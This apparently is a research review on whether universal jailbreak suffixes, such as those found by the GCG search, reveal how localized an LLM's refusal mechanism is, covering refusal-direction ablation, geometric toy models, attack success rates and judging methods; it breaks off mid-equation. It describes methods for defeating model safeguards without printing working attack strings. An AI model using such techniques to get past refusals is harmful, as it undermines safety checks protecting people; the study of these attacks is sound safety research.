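# Using universal attacks to measure how localized a model's safety behavior is

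## What are universal attacks and localized safety behavior?

Refusal is when a chat assistant built on a large language model declines to carry out a request, here mostly one judged harmful. For example, a typical assistant says it cannot help when someone asks how to break into a house. A universal attack is one fixed input that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests when added to them. Refusal is localized if it depends on some small part of the model or of its output, and distributed if it depends on much of the model at once. If a single input can switch off the refusal of very different requests, those refusals may have something in common inside the model, and perhaps something small.

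### How chat models come to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version gave none.

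The difference comes from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores the replies, and training shifts the chat model toward replies that score well. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes this sequence. Both stages grade the text of a reply without specifying which internal parts of the model should produce refusals, so researchers have to find out by experiment which parts do.

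Developers' training goals have also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, the company changed the reinforcement learning stage to score the output instead. Each reply's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply gets zero however useful it is, while a refusal that offers a good alternative can still get a high reward. A model trained this way has options besides full compliance and outright refusal. Much of the research on localized refusal relies on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which were released before this change.

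### One request through a model

Suppose someone types "How do I pick a lock?" into Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma 2 model, whose parameters anyone can download. Software splits the question into about seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 256,128 entries. It then wraps the question in a chat template, so the model receives a marker that opens a turn, the label "user", the question, a marker that closes the turn, another opening marker, and the label "model". The template tokens are the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

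The model turns each token into a vector of 2,304 numbers, and 26 layers revise these vectors one after another. Every layer has two components. Attention lets each position take in information from itself and from earlier positions, through eight heads that each have their own pattern of what to read. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind) works on each position's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and, leaving out some rescaling steps,

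$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Because the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can remove one of them, or remove the part of each that points a certain way, and watch what happens to the reply.

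Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) note in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that only attention carries information from one position to another. The template tokens are identical for every request, so the vector at the last one can differ between a question about locks and a question about bread only because attention has brought in information from earlier positions. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at this last position into a probability for each vocabulary entry and draws the first token of the reply. An "I", as in "I cannot help with that", probably begins a refusal, while "Sure" probably begins an answer. The model then appends the token and runs again for the next one.

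Tokens also cannot attend to later tokens, so a string that an attacker puts after the request cannot change the vectors at the request's positions. It can only affect the vectors at its own positions, at the template tokens that follow it, and in the reply.

### Universal attacks and transfer

Most of the universal attacks in this literature are adversarial suffixes: short strings, usually meaningless to people, that a search procedure finds and an attacker appends to a request. The universality score of a suffix $s$ is the share of held-out harmful requests on which it succeeds:

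$$U(s) = \frac{\text{held-out harmful requests on which } s \text{ succeeds}}{\text{held-out harmful requests tried}}$$

A suffix that works on 30 of 100 held-out requests, meaning requests not used in the search for the suffix, scores 0.30. If the test reused requests from the search, the score might be high only because the suffix was fitted to them. A specified judge, often another model, decides what counts as a success.

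Universal attacks predate chat assistants. By 2017, computer vision researchers had shown that one fixed perturbation could fool an image classifier on many different pictures. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended this to text, using short token sequences that push a model toward a chosen output whatever the input. In one test, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and adding a single word made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues considered such triggers useful for analysis as well as attack, because an input that works everywhere exposes "global model behavior". They traced this failure to the training data, where the trigger words appeared far too often with particular labels. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable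 Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, then used the approach to overcome refusals. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to propose token replacements and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They searched for one suffix using 25 harmful behaviors and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna-7B, a lightly protected open model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the strongest earlier method they tested reached 35%.

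Universality is a matter of degree. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on a single harmful instruction, and paired them with 741 instructions, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% (about 15) of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. These percentages include the instruction used to optimize the suffix, but one instruction out of 741 makes little difference. So a suffix can be fairly universal even if it was optimized on only one instruction.

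*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model transfer, where a suffix works on other requests, from inter-model transfer, where it works on other models. It shows intra-model transfer as a grid, with a row for each request, a column for each suffix and a colored cell for each success. A vulnerable request appears as a dense row and a potent suffix as a dense column, so the universality score is in effect the density of a column. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

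Only intra-model transfer is direct evidence about how one model is built. When a suffix also works on a second model, the result depends on both models and what they share. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on open models against commercial ones. Counting a success whenever any of several suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2. One reason they suggest for the high rates on GPT models is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer can also depend on direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less protected Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. If a suffix scored 0.98 on the model it was made on and failed on every other, that failure would not be evidence that refusal in the first model is broad. In the rest of this report, "transfer" without qualification means transfer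 between models.

### What "localized" can mean

Researchers who call refusal localized are often measuring different things.

Some researchers measure how localized a behavior is by counting the directions it depends on. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and refusal might depend on only one or a few directions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and they switched refusal off by removing that direction at every layer and token position. A behavior can therefore depend on a single direction even when the signal runs through every layer of the network.

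Safety behavior can be localized in particular layers of the network or at particular positions in the text. Among positions, the template tokens are an obvious candidate. For layers, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training and measured how much refusal transferred. They added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the block that helped most at each step, and layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. But this shows only that layers 8–11 were the best single block. The combination that often did better than copying all the MLP weights contained six of the seven or eight blocks.

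Localization can also be measured by counting the components or weights involved. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which attention and MLP components write the refusal direction into the residual stream. They removed the direction from the outputs of selected components only. In four models, doing this for 28–48% of components achieved 88–101% of the effect of removing the direction from the stream directly. In Gemma 2 2B the subset was 13 of 27 components, which is sparse in the sense that the rest are dispensable but is still close to half. The fraction can look much smaller when individual weights are counted. Zong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues that put the safety-critical regions at about 3% of a model's parameters. Both findings can hold because a component contains millions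 of weights and needs only a few of them to matter.

Finally, refusal can be localized in the output, meaning that safety training mainly affects one part of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that the token-by-token predictions of chat models and their base models on harmful answers differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful instructions. This doesn't show where in the network refusal is computed, since a choice confined to the first token could still depend on every layer.

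### Redundancy

Redundancy is different from all of these. A behavior is redundant if several parts of the model can each produce it alone. For example, a model might have two small, separate mechanisms that can each trigger a refusal. Both are localized by any standard, but if an experimenter disables one, the model still refuses. The result looks the same as if the disabled mechanism had never mattered, or as if refusal were spread across so many parts that no single one could matter.

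*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a null result of this kind from its search for a compact refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Switching off each of the 336 attention heads in turn lowered the refusal rate by 0.00 every time. This rules out a single indispensable head, but it doesn't distinguish between backup heads, a diffuse mechanism, and a mechanism in the MLPs, which the search did not cover.

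Removal experiments can also understate how much a component did, because later components often seem to make up for its loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that certain later units already counteract the main signal in the intact model and do so less as the signal weakens, so nothing new switches on after a deletion. Of the 81 later units tested in four models, 68 responded to the main signal in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those counteracted it. The task was judging whether statements were true or false, so whether refusal works this way remains open, but the caution against judging a component's importance from a single deletion applies to any behavior.

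The word "redundant" is also used more loosely. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction only from the components outside their sparse subset. Gemma 2 2B then gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests and Qwen3-4B to 34.6%, so they conclude that Qwen3-4B encodes refusal more redundantly. Under the strict definition, this looks more like sharing than backup. A true backup would have kept Qwen3-4B refusing when they silenced the main subset, but silencing it had 90.9% of the full effect.

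Universal attacks provide a different kind of evidence because they change only the model's input, not the model itself. Researchers can measure whether a universal attack exists for a given model, how long it has to be, and how much searching it takes to find. It is not obvious that these measurements can show whether refusal depends on one direction, sits in a few layers or components, governs only the opening of the reply, or has backups. GCG searches for suffixes that make the reply open with agreement, so its 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat might reflect a single internal direction that the suffix suppresses, or only that safety training mostly affected the first few words of the reply.

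## Why would a universal attack point to a narrow mechanism?

A universal attack is evidence for a narrow mechanism only to the extent that such an attack would be harder to make if the model refused different requests through unrelated mechanisms.

How much harder depends partly on geometry, and we can work out that part with a toy model. The toy model is an illustration, not a published result or a description of any real network.

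### One detector

Suppose a chat model refuses whenever an activation $x$ reaches far enough along a unit vector $d$, meaning that $d \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. This rule is a detector. Suppose also that every harmful request exceeds the threshold by the same margin $m$, and that an attack adds a fixed vector $s$ to the activation. The attack succeeds if it lowers $d \cdot x$ by at least $m$. The shortest vector that does this is $s = -m\,d$, which has length $m$.

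That shift doesn't depend on the request, so with one detector, a universal attack is no harder than an attack on a single request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network with the same kind of linear readout, and there too the most damaging internal shift of a given length lies along the readout direction. Other directions are much less efficient. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the cosine between a random direction and $d$ typically has a magnitude of about 1/48. Even if the cosine is positive, a shift in that direction would need a length of about $48m$.

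### Several detectors

Now suppose there are $k$ detectors, any of which can cause a refusal, and that different requests set off different ones. One might respond to fraud and another to weapons. An attack on a single fraud request still needs a shift of length $m$, because it only has to lower the fraud detector's reading. A universal attack has to lower all $k$ readings by $m$. If the detectors are at right angles, lowering one reading doesn't lower the others, so by the Pythagorean theorem the shortest universal shift has length $m\sqrt{k}$. With 25 detectors, that is $5m$.

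Detectors for different kinds of harm probably overlap, though. If every pair has cosine $c$, the shortest universal shift has length

$$L = m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

To see why, take the average of the $k$ detector vectors. A shift that lowers every reading by $m$ also lowers the reading along this average by $m$. The average has squared length $(1+(k-1)c)/k$, which is less than 1. Lowering the reading along a vector of length $\ell$ by $m$ takes a shift of length at least $m/\ell$. A shift directly opposite the average reaches this minimum, because by symmetry it lowers all the readings equally.

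Squaring $L/m$ gives an effective number of detectors: how many right-angled detectors would require a shift of the same length.

| Detectors ($k$) | Cosine of each pair ($c$) | Shortest universal shift | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $m$ | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | $5m$ | 25 |
| 25 | 0.1 | $2.71m$ | 7.4 |
| 11 | 0.5 | $1.35m$ | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | $1.41m$ | 2.0 |

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed 11 refusal directions in one model and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to the row with 11 detectors. In the toy model, the effective number of these distinct but related detectors is less than two. Adding more detectors hardly changes this, because the effective number can never exceed $1/c$.

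### What the length of an attack can reveal

The existence of a universal shift is, by itself, weak evidence of a narrow mechanism. Such a shift exists for any set of detectors whose directions are linearly independent, even 2,304 detectors at right angles in a 2,304-dimensional space. It fails to exist only when detectors conflict, as when one fires if a reading is too high and another fires if the same reading is too low.

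The length of the universal shift is more informative, if it can be compared with something such as the length of an attack made for a single request. If the universal shift has to be five times as long, that is consistent with 25 detectors whose directions are at right angles to each other. If the two are about equally long, there may be one detector or a great many that overlap, and comparing lengths doesn't distinguish these cases.

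The ratio also doesn't measure redundancy. If every harmful request sets off all 25 detectors, each detector is a backup for the others, and an attack on a single request must defeat all 25. That takes a shift of $5m$, the same as the universal attack, so the ratio is 1, as it would be for a single detector. The ratio therefore measures how much the refusals of different requests differ, not how many parts can produce each refusal.

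Very dissimilar universal attacks can all succeed against a single narrow mechanism, so the variety of successful attacks also doesn't show how many detectors a model has. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that at most $1/\alpha^2$ vectors at right angles to each other can all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with one given direction. An attacker who can make shifts of length $5m$ therefore has up to 25 shifts at right angles to each other that all work against one detector. The same paper found an average of about 44 perturbations per image, all at right angles to each other, that fooled a small digit classifier.

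A more basic limit is that attack results alone don't show how a network represents its input. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that give the same output for every input, but the internal vectors of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation can change the angles between directions, so detectors at right angles in one network might overlap heavily in the other. Every universal attack on the input would still have the same universality score on both, because any change to the input affects both outputs identically. To learn anything about the angles, a researcher has to look at the activations too.

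### Universal perturbations in image classifiers

Computer vision researchers made this inference first, and they tested it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for one faint pattern that would change a network's label for most photographs. They limited the pattern's length to 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for the average photograph. In each of six networks, a single pattern changed the labels of 82 to 90% of validation images that the search had not used. In CaffeNet, the network they analyzed most closely, the pattern changed about 85% of labels, while random patterns of the same length changed only 10%.

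They then asked why such short patterns exist. For each image, they computed the smallest change that would alter its label. This change is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface separating images with different labels, so its direction corresponds to $d$ for that image. They argue that if these directions were unrelated across images, the best universal pattern would have to be about as long as a random pattern that works, which for most images is roughly 20,000. The pattern they found was a tenth of that length.

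To see how related the directions were, they scaled each to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. These measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular axes, starting with the axis that captures the most. A classifier with two labels and one flat boundary would have a single nonzero singular value, because all its columns would be parallel. With random columns, the values fall slowly. CaffeNet's values fell quickly, which suggests that most of the directions lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

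Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this by picking a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 axes. The vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that they had not used to compute the axes. That is almost four times the rate for unrestricted random vectors, so the subspace matters. But it is less than half the rate of the optimized pattern, and the researchers chose the subspace's 100 dimensions rather than measuring how many were needed. The result supports the idea that images share a set of directions, but doesn't show that they share a single one.

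The singular values may also change when a network does. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found the same rapid fall in singular values for perturbations made for individual images, but a slower fall in a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked examples). This fits the idea that making a network more robust leaves its weaknesses less concentrated, although digit images are a very simple case.

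### Where the assumptions fail

The toy model makes three assumptions, none of which holds exactly. It assumes that detectors are linear, that the attack shifts every request's activation by the same vector, and that some text can produce whatever shift the attacker needs.

The linear explanation failed even in the vision work. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved a counterpart of $m\sqrt{k}$ for classifiers with flat boundaries. If the boundary directions lie roughly in a subspace of $q$ dimensions, some universal direction works at a length proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. But in deep networks $q$ was too large for this bound to explain how short the real patterns were. They attribute the shortness to curvature. In certain directions that many images share, the boundary bends toward the images, so a fixed pattern crosses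 it sooner than it would cross a flat one.

They tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on a standard set of tiny photographs. They used 100 images to find the shared directions in which the boundary curves most strongly. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of the labels of unseen images. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary directions, the approach of the 2016 paper, changed fewer labels. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share the same curved directions. Curvature doesn't make every classifier easier to attack, because how easily an image can be attacked depends on its distance from the boundary, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. But if refusal has curved boundaries of this kind, a universal shift could be much shorter than the flat formula predicts,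 and we would underestimate the effective number of detectors.

The assumption of an identical shift fails because the template tokens take in information from the request as well as the suffix, so the same suffix can produce different shifts on different requests. A suffix might then lower the fraud detector's reading for fraud requests and the weapons detector's reading for weapons requests, without ever lowering both at once. It would be universal, and each shift would need only length $m$, however many detectors there were. An experimenter who saw only the lengths would conclude that there was a single detector.

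An experimenter with access to a model's internals can add any vector to its activations, which is called steering, but a user can only choose tokens. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that exactly reproduces a steered activation. Intuitively, there are only countably many possible prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a shift away from one point has essentially no chance of landing on another. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors such as the refusal direction. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely leads to a mismatch at the next.

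The experiments in the same paper fit the theorem. Mishra and colleagues could reconstruct the original prompt exactly from ordinary activations in three small chat models. When they shifted the activations against the refusal direction, the reconstruction failed at the first token for every prompt they tried. In another test, on Llama-3.2-1B, prompts with many example exchanges overcame refusal. But the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the prompts and the steering produced similar behavior through different activations.

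The theorem covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. An attack on a detector doesn't need an exact match, because any activation on the right side of the threshold will do. Still, the theorem suggests that if researchers can switch off refusal with one internal direction but can't find a universal suffix, refusal doesn't necessarily have many detectors. There may be no text that comes close enough to producing the required shift.

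### A rival explanation

So far, the attack has had to push the detectors' readings down. It could instead stop the request from reaching them. Let $r$ be what the request contributes to the activation, and suppose an attack leaves only a fraction $g$ of it. A detector that read $\theta + m$ now reads $g(\theta + m)$, which is no higher than the threshold when

$$g \le \frac{\theta}{\theta + m}$$

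for any positive threshold. The number of detectors does not appear in this condition, and neither do the angles between them. If the margin equals the threshold, halving the request's contribution silences one detector or a thousand. An attack of this kind would be universal even against refusal that was spread across the whole model.

For the rival explanation to hold, the request must be faint in the computation that determines whether the model refuses, but still available when the model writes its answer. This is possible in a transformer. The suffix could dominate the template tokens just before the reply starts, while later tokens in the reply still attend directly to the request. The rival explanation therefore still involves some localization. It requires a bottleneck between the request and the detectors, perhaps at a few token positions, but the detectors themselves need not be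 narrow.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found something similar in vision. They recorded a network's full list of output scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two combined, then measured how closely the combined scores correlated with each of the other two lists. With a universal perturbation designed to make the network label everything a sea lion, the combined scores correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. Universal perturbations without a chosen target showed the same pattern less strongly. Perturbations made for a single image also changed the network's label, but the combined scores still mostly reflected the image.

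If universal attacks drown out the input while request-specific attacks make small adjustments to it, the two work in different ways, and the ratio of their lengths is no longer a count of anything. Universal attacks show signs of drowning out the input in language models too. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more universal suffixes dominate the model's attention more strongly.

Some attacks also succeed where a particular detector should no longer be the weak point. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to keep refusing even when its refusal feature is removed. GCG could still make this model comply with some harmful requests. The attacks may have bypassed the feature, or the original estimate of the feature may have been too narrow. The paper leans toward the second explanation because the successful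 prompts often looked very different from the harmless instructions used for the estimate, and it recommends using a more varied set of instructions.

### A control with no refusal at stake

If universal suffixes also work where there is nothing to refuse, their success on chat models may have little to do with refusal in particular. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) provides a test by attacking Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that reads a document and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev writes no text, so it cannot refuse. The main experiment used nine public datasets, with questions such as whether a news item is about sports or a patent is about chemistry.

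For each dataset, they searched for one suffix using ten documents. They banned words that name the subject of the question, so that adding the suffix could not change the correct answer. They then tried the suffixes on held-out documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". The suffixes flipped 114 of 264 answers to "no", or 43%, while a neutral note flipped none. The rate varied from 10% to 67% between datasets. Suffixes made for a single document succeeded on 58 of 180 targets, or 32%. The universal searches had larger budgets, so comparing these rates does not fairly show which attack is harder.

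Liu and colleagues also altered the suffixes to test why they worked. The original suffixes flipped 46% of the answers in a second run, but deleting or reversing the word for the negative answer, or shuffling the tokens, cut this to 3% or less. They conclude that the suffixes act as fixed surface patterns rather than as instructions. On five of the datasets, suffixes that flipped the answer to a true-or-false question left it correct on all 150 documents when the same question offered named options. Some suffixes also worked across subjects. One that they found on full-length scientific papers flipped the answers for 90 to 100% of the documents they tried in each of five other datasets, but the average over all pairs of datasets was 18%.

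In the toy model, questions about sports and patents may share a final step that turns evidence into a true-or-false answer, and the suffixes may act on that step. A chat model also has shared steps, such as choosing the first token of a reply, whether or not the reply is a refusal. A universal suffix could exploit a step like this. Its success would then reveal a narrow point in how the model starts its replies, but wouldn't show how the model recognizes harm.

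Jev's weights are not public, so outsiders can't check whether its decisions depend on a few directions or many, and the experiment doesn't show that broad mechanisms produce universal attacks. But a 43% universality score can occur without any refusal. A similar score on a chat model would therefore be stronger evidence of a narrow safety mechanism if comparable suffixes failed to switch that model's harmless behaviors.

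## How are the existence, size and ease of finding universal attacks measured?

To compare suffixes that switch off refusal with suffixes that switch harmless behaviors, researchers need to measure how widely each suffix works, how large it is and how hard it is to find. Anthropic published a draft scale that scores jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) separately on how many distinct tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily an attacker could obtain them. A jailbreak could work on every task and still score zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

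### Existence and the spread of scores

The existence of a universal attack hardly distinguishes one model from another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The universality scores of many attacks on the same model are more informative.

The 1,200 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues collected for Gemma 2 2B give such a distribution, with scores of up to 60% on 741 requests. The researchers ran 300 searches, each on a different request, and took the remaining suffixes from intermediate steps of searches. The share of strong suffixes in the collection therefore isn't the chance that a new search will find one.

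A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring that chance. For each of three models, the researchers ran the search separately on ten requests, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also tried an altered objective that rewards a suffix for drawing the model's attention, and a search that optimized one suffix on all ten requests together.

| Model | Average score, ordinary search | Average score, altered objective | Ordinary single-request suffixes that beat the ten-request suffix |
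|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 33.6% |

Very different situations can produce the same average. Gemma's 11.2% could mean that every suffix works on about one request in nine, or that one suffix in nine works on every request and the rest work on none. The best score rises with the number of searches, so a high one might mean only that the researchers ran more of them. If 1% of searches produce a suffix that works on half of all requests, ten searches have about a 10% chance of finding one and 300 have a 95% chance.

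The full distribution is also a better test of the toy model from the previous section. If there were one detector, all requests had the same margin, and a suffix shifted every request equally, that suffix would work on all requests or none. Scores such as 20% or 60% therefore mean that at least one of these assumptions is false. If only the margins vary, the successes should be nested, so that a strong suffix succeeds on every request that a weaker one does. If they aren't nested, there may be several detectors, or the same suffix may shift different requests differently. Checking this requires results for every pair of request and suffix, because two suffixes that each score 20% might work on the same requests or on entirely different ones.

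### What counts as a success

The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the reply against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and count the attack as a failure if any appear and a success otherwise. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts a suffix that only makes the model output gibberish as a success, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. It also counts the attack as a failure when the model apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions. Phrase matching is probably even less accurate for newer models, because a model trained to offer safe alternatives, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do, can withhold the harmful part without using any of the phrases.

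The alternative is to have a model grade the harmful content of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades each reply from 0 to 1. They counted 0.65 and above as a success, 0.35 and below as a failure, and anything between as borderline. In some of the failures, the model agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence. A judge that checked only for an agreeable opening would have counted these as successes. The success rate also depends on the cut-offs. If a suffix produced 100 clear successes and 60 borderline replies on the 741 requests, its success rate would be 13.5% under their rule, but a more lenient cut-off could raise it to 21.6%.

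Content graders' scores also depend on both refusal and ability. If a suffix switches off a small model's refusal but the model knows too little to give a useful answer, a strict grader may record a failed attack. The UK AI Security Institute cautions about the reverse case, where a model complies but the information may be inaccurate or useless to a novice. Grading content makes sense for estimating danger, but finding where refusal is located requires knowing whether the model stopped declining. A judge that sorts replies into refusals, attempts to comply and gibberish would be better for that purpose.

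Judging errors matter most when scores are low. Llama 3.1's average of 2.1% is about 16 requests out of 741, and a judge that wrongly counted 2% of refusals as successful attacks would give nearly the same score with no attack at all. A control helps, such as the meaningless suffix of repeated punctuation whose score Ben-Tov and colleagues plotted alongside those of real suffixes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

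Another safeguard is to use several judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If each judge independently got 10% of replies wrong, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%, though real judges probably share some blind spots. Re-examining only the apparent successes can lower the count but never raise it, because successes that the original judge missed are not reviewed.

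People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

### Where the attack tokens go

Nearly all of these scores come from suffixes, and the results can change if the attack tokens go somewhere else. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to attack five open chat models on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They optimized the tokens once as a suffix and once as a prefix, placed before the request. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%). Placement also changed the ranking of models. Mistral-7B looked more vulnerable than Vicuna-7B to suffixes (94% against 91%) but less vulnerable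 to prefixes (71% against 83%).

They then tried each attack in both positions and counted a success if either worked. For prefixes made on Vicuna-7B, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99%. The largest change was in transfer between models. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B worked on Vicuna-7B 24% of the time as suffixes, and 73% when either position counted. Some of the gain comes from having a second try. Each attack also seems to have been made for a single request, so these rates measure attack success, not universality. But it would be surprising if placement did not affect universal attacks too.

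Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the vectors at the request's positions, so it might alter how the model represents the request. In the successful suffix attacks, the model paid more attention to the attack tokens in later layers. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in the successful prefix attacks, the model still attended mainly to the request in most layers. This makes it less likely that every successful attack works by drawing the model's attention away from the request.

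### Size

The most obvious measure of an attack's size is the length of its suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, but that length was a setting of their search rather than a finding about the models. To measure size this way, a researcher would have to shorten the suffix until no search could reach some fixed universality score. Comparing models would also require a common unit, such as bits, because vocabularies differ in size. Choosing 20 tokens from Gemma 2's vocabulary takes about 359 bits, while choosing 20 from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312.

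The length of a shift in the toy model corresponds more closely to distance in activation space. A researcher can measure the distance between the activations at the last template token with and without the suffix, at a chosen layer. Distance between input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, is less useful here because a suffix adds new tokens, which have no originals to compare with, whereas an image perturbation changes existing pixels. Raw activation distances can't be compared between models, because the vectors differ in dimension and typical length.

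The suffix push is how far a suffix moves a request's activation away from the refusal direction. Comparisons between models are fairer if this push is divided by another distance in the same model and layer, such as the gap between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. With that gap as the divisor, a push of 1 would move an average harmful request to the harmless mean along that axis. This removes differences in overall scale, but not differences in how each network stretches particular directions.

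An older approach counts how many activations the attacker has to control. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, let an attacker change the activations at the first few token positions directly, and asked how much of the model's output this could dictate word for word. The longest output the attacker could fix, $t_{\max}$ tokens, followed

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

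where $a$ is the number of positions under the attacker's control, $f$ is the fraction of dimensions used at each, $n$ is the number of different prompts that the same perturbation has to work on, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one position was enough to fix about 24 output tokens. An attacker who could only choose text needed about eight tokens for every output token.

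In this formula, doubling the number of prompts, $n$, halves the output that the attacker can fix for each. Fort gave each prompt its own unrelated target, so this is roughly how much universality reduces the attacker's control when the prompts have nothing useful in common. At eight tokens of text per output token, a 20-token suffix would fix two or three output tokens on one prompt. If the same division by $n$ applied to text, it would fix almost nothing on each of 100 prompts. Real universal suffixes do far better, which suggests that they exploit something the requests share. That need not be a refusal mechanism, since "Sure" is already a fairly likely way for a chat model to start a reply, whereas Fort's targets were arbitrary. The eight-token figure also comes from a small model and may not hold for larger ones.

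To compare models, Fort converted the results into how many bits of input the attacker must control to determine one bit of output:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

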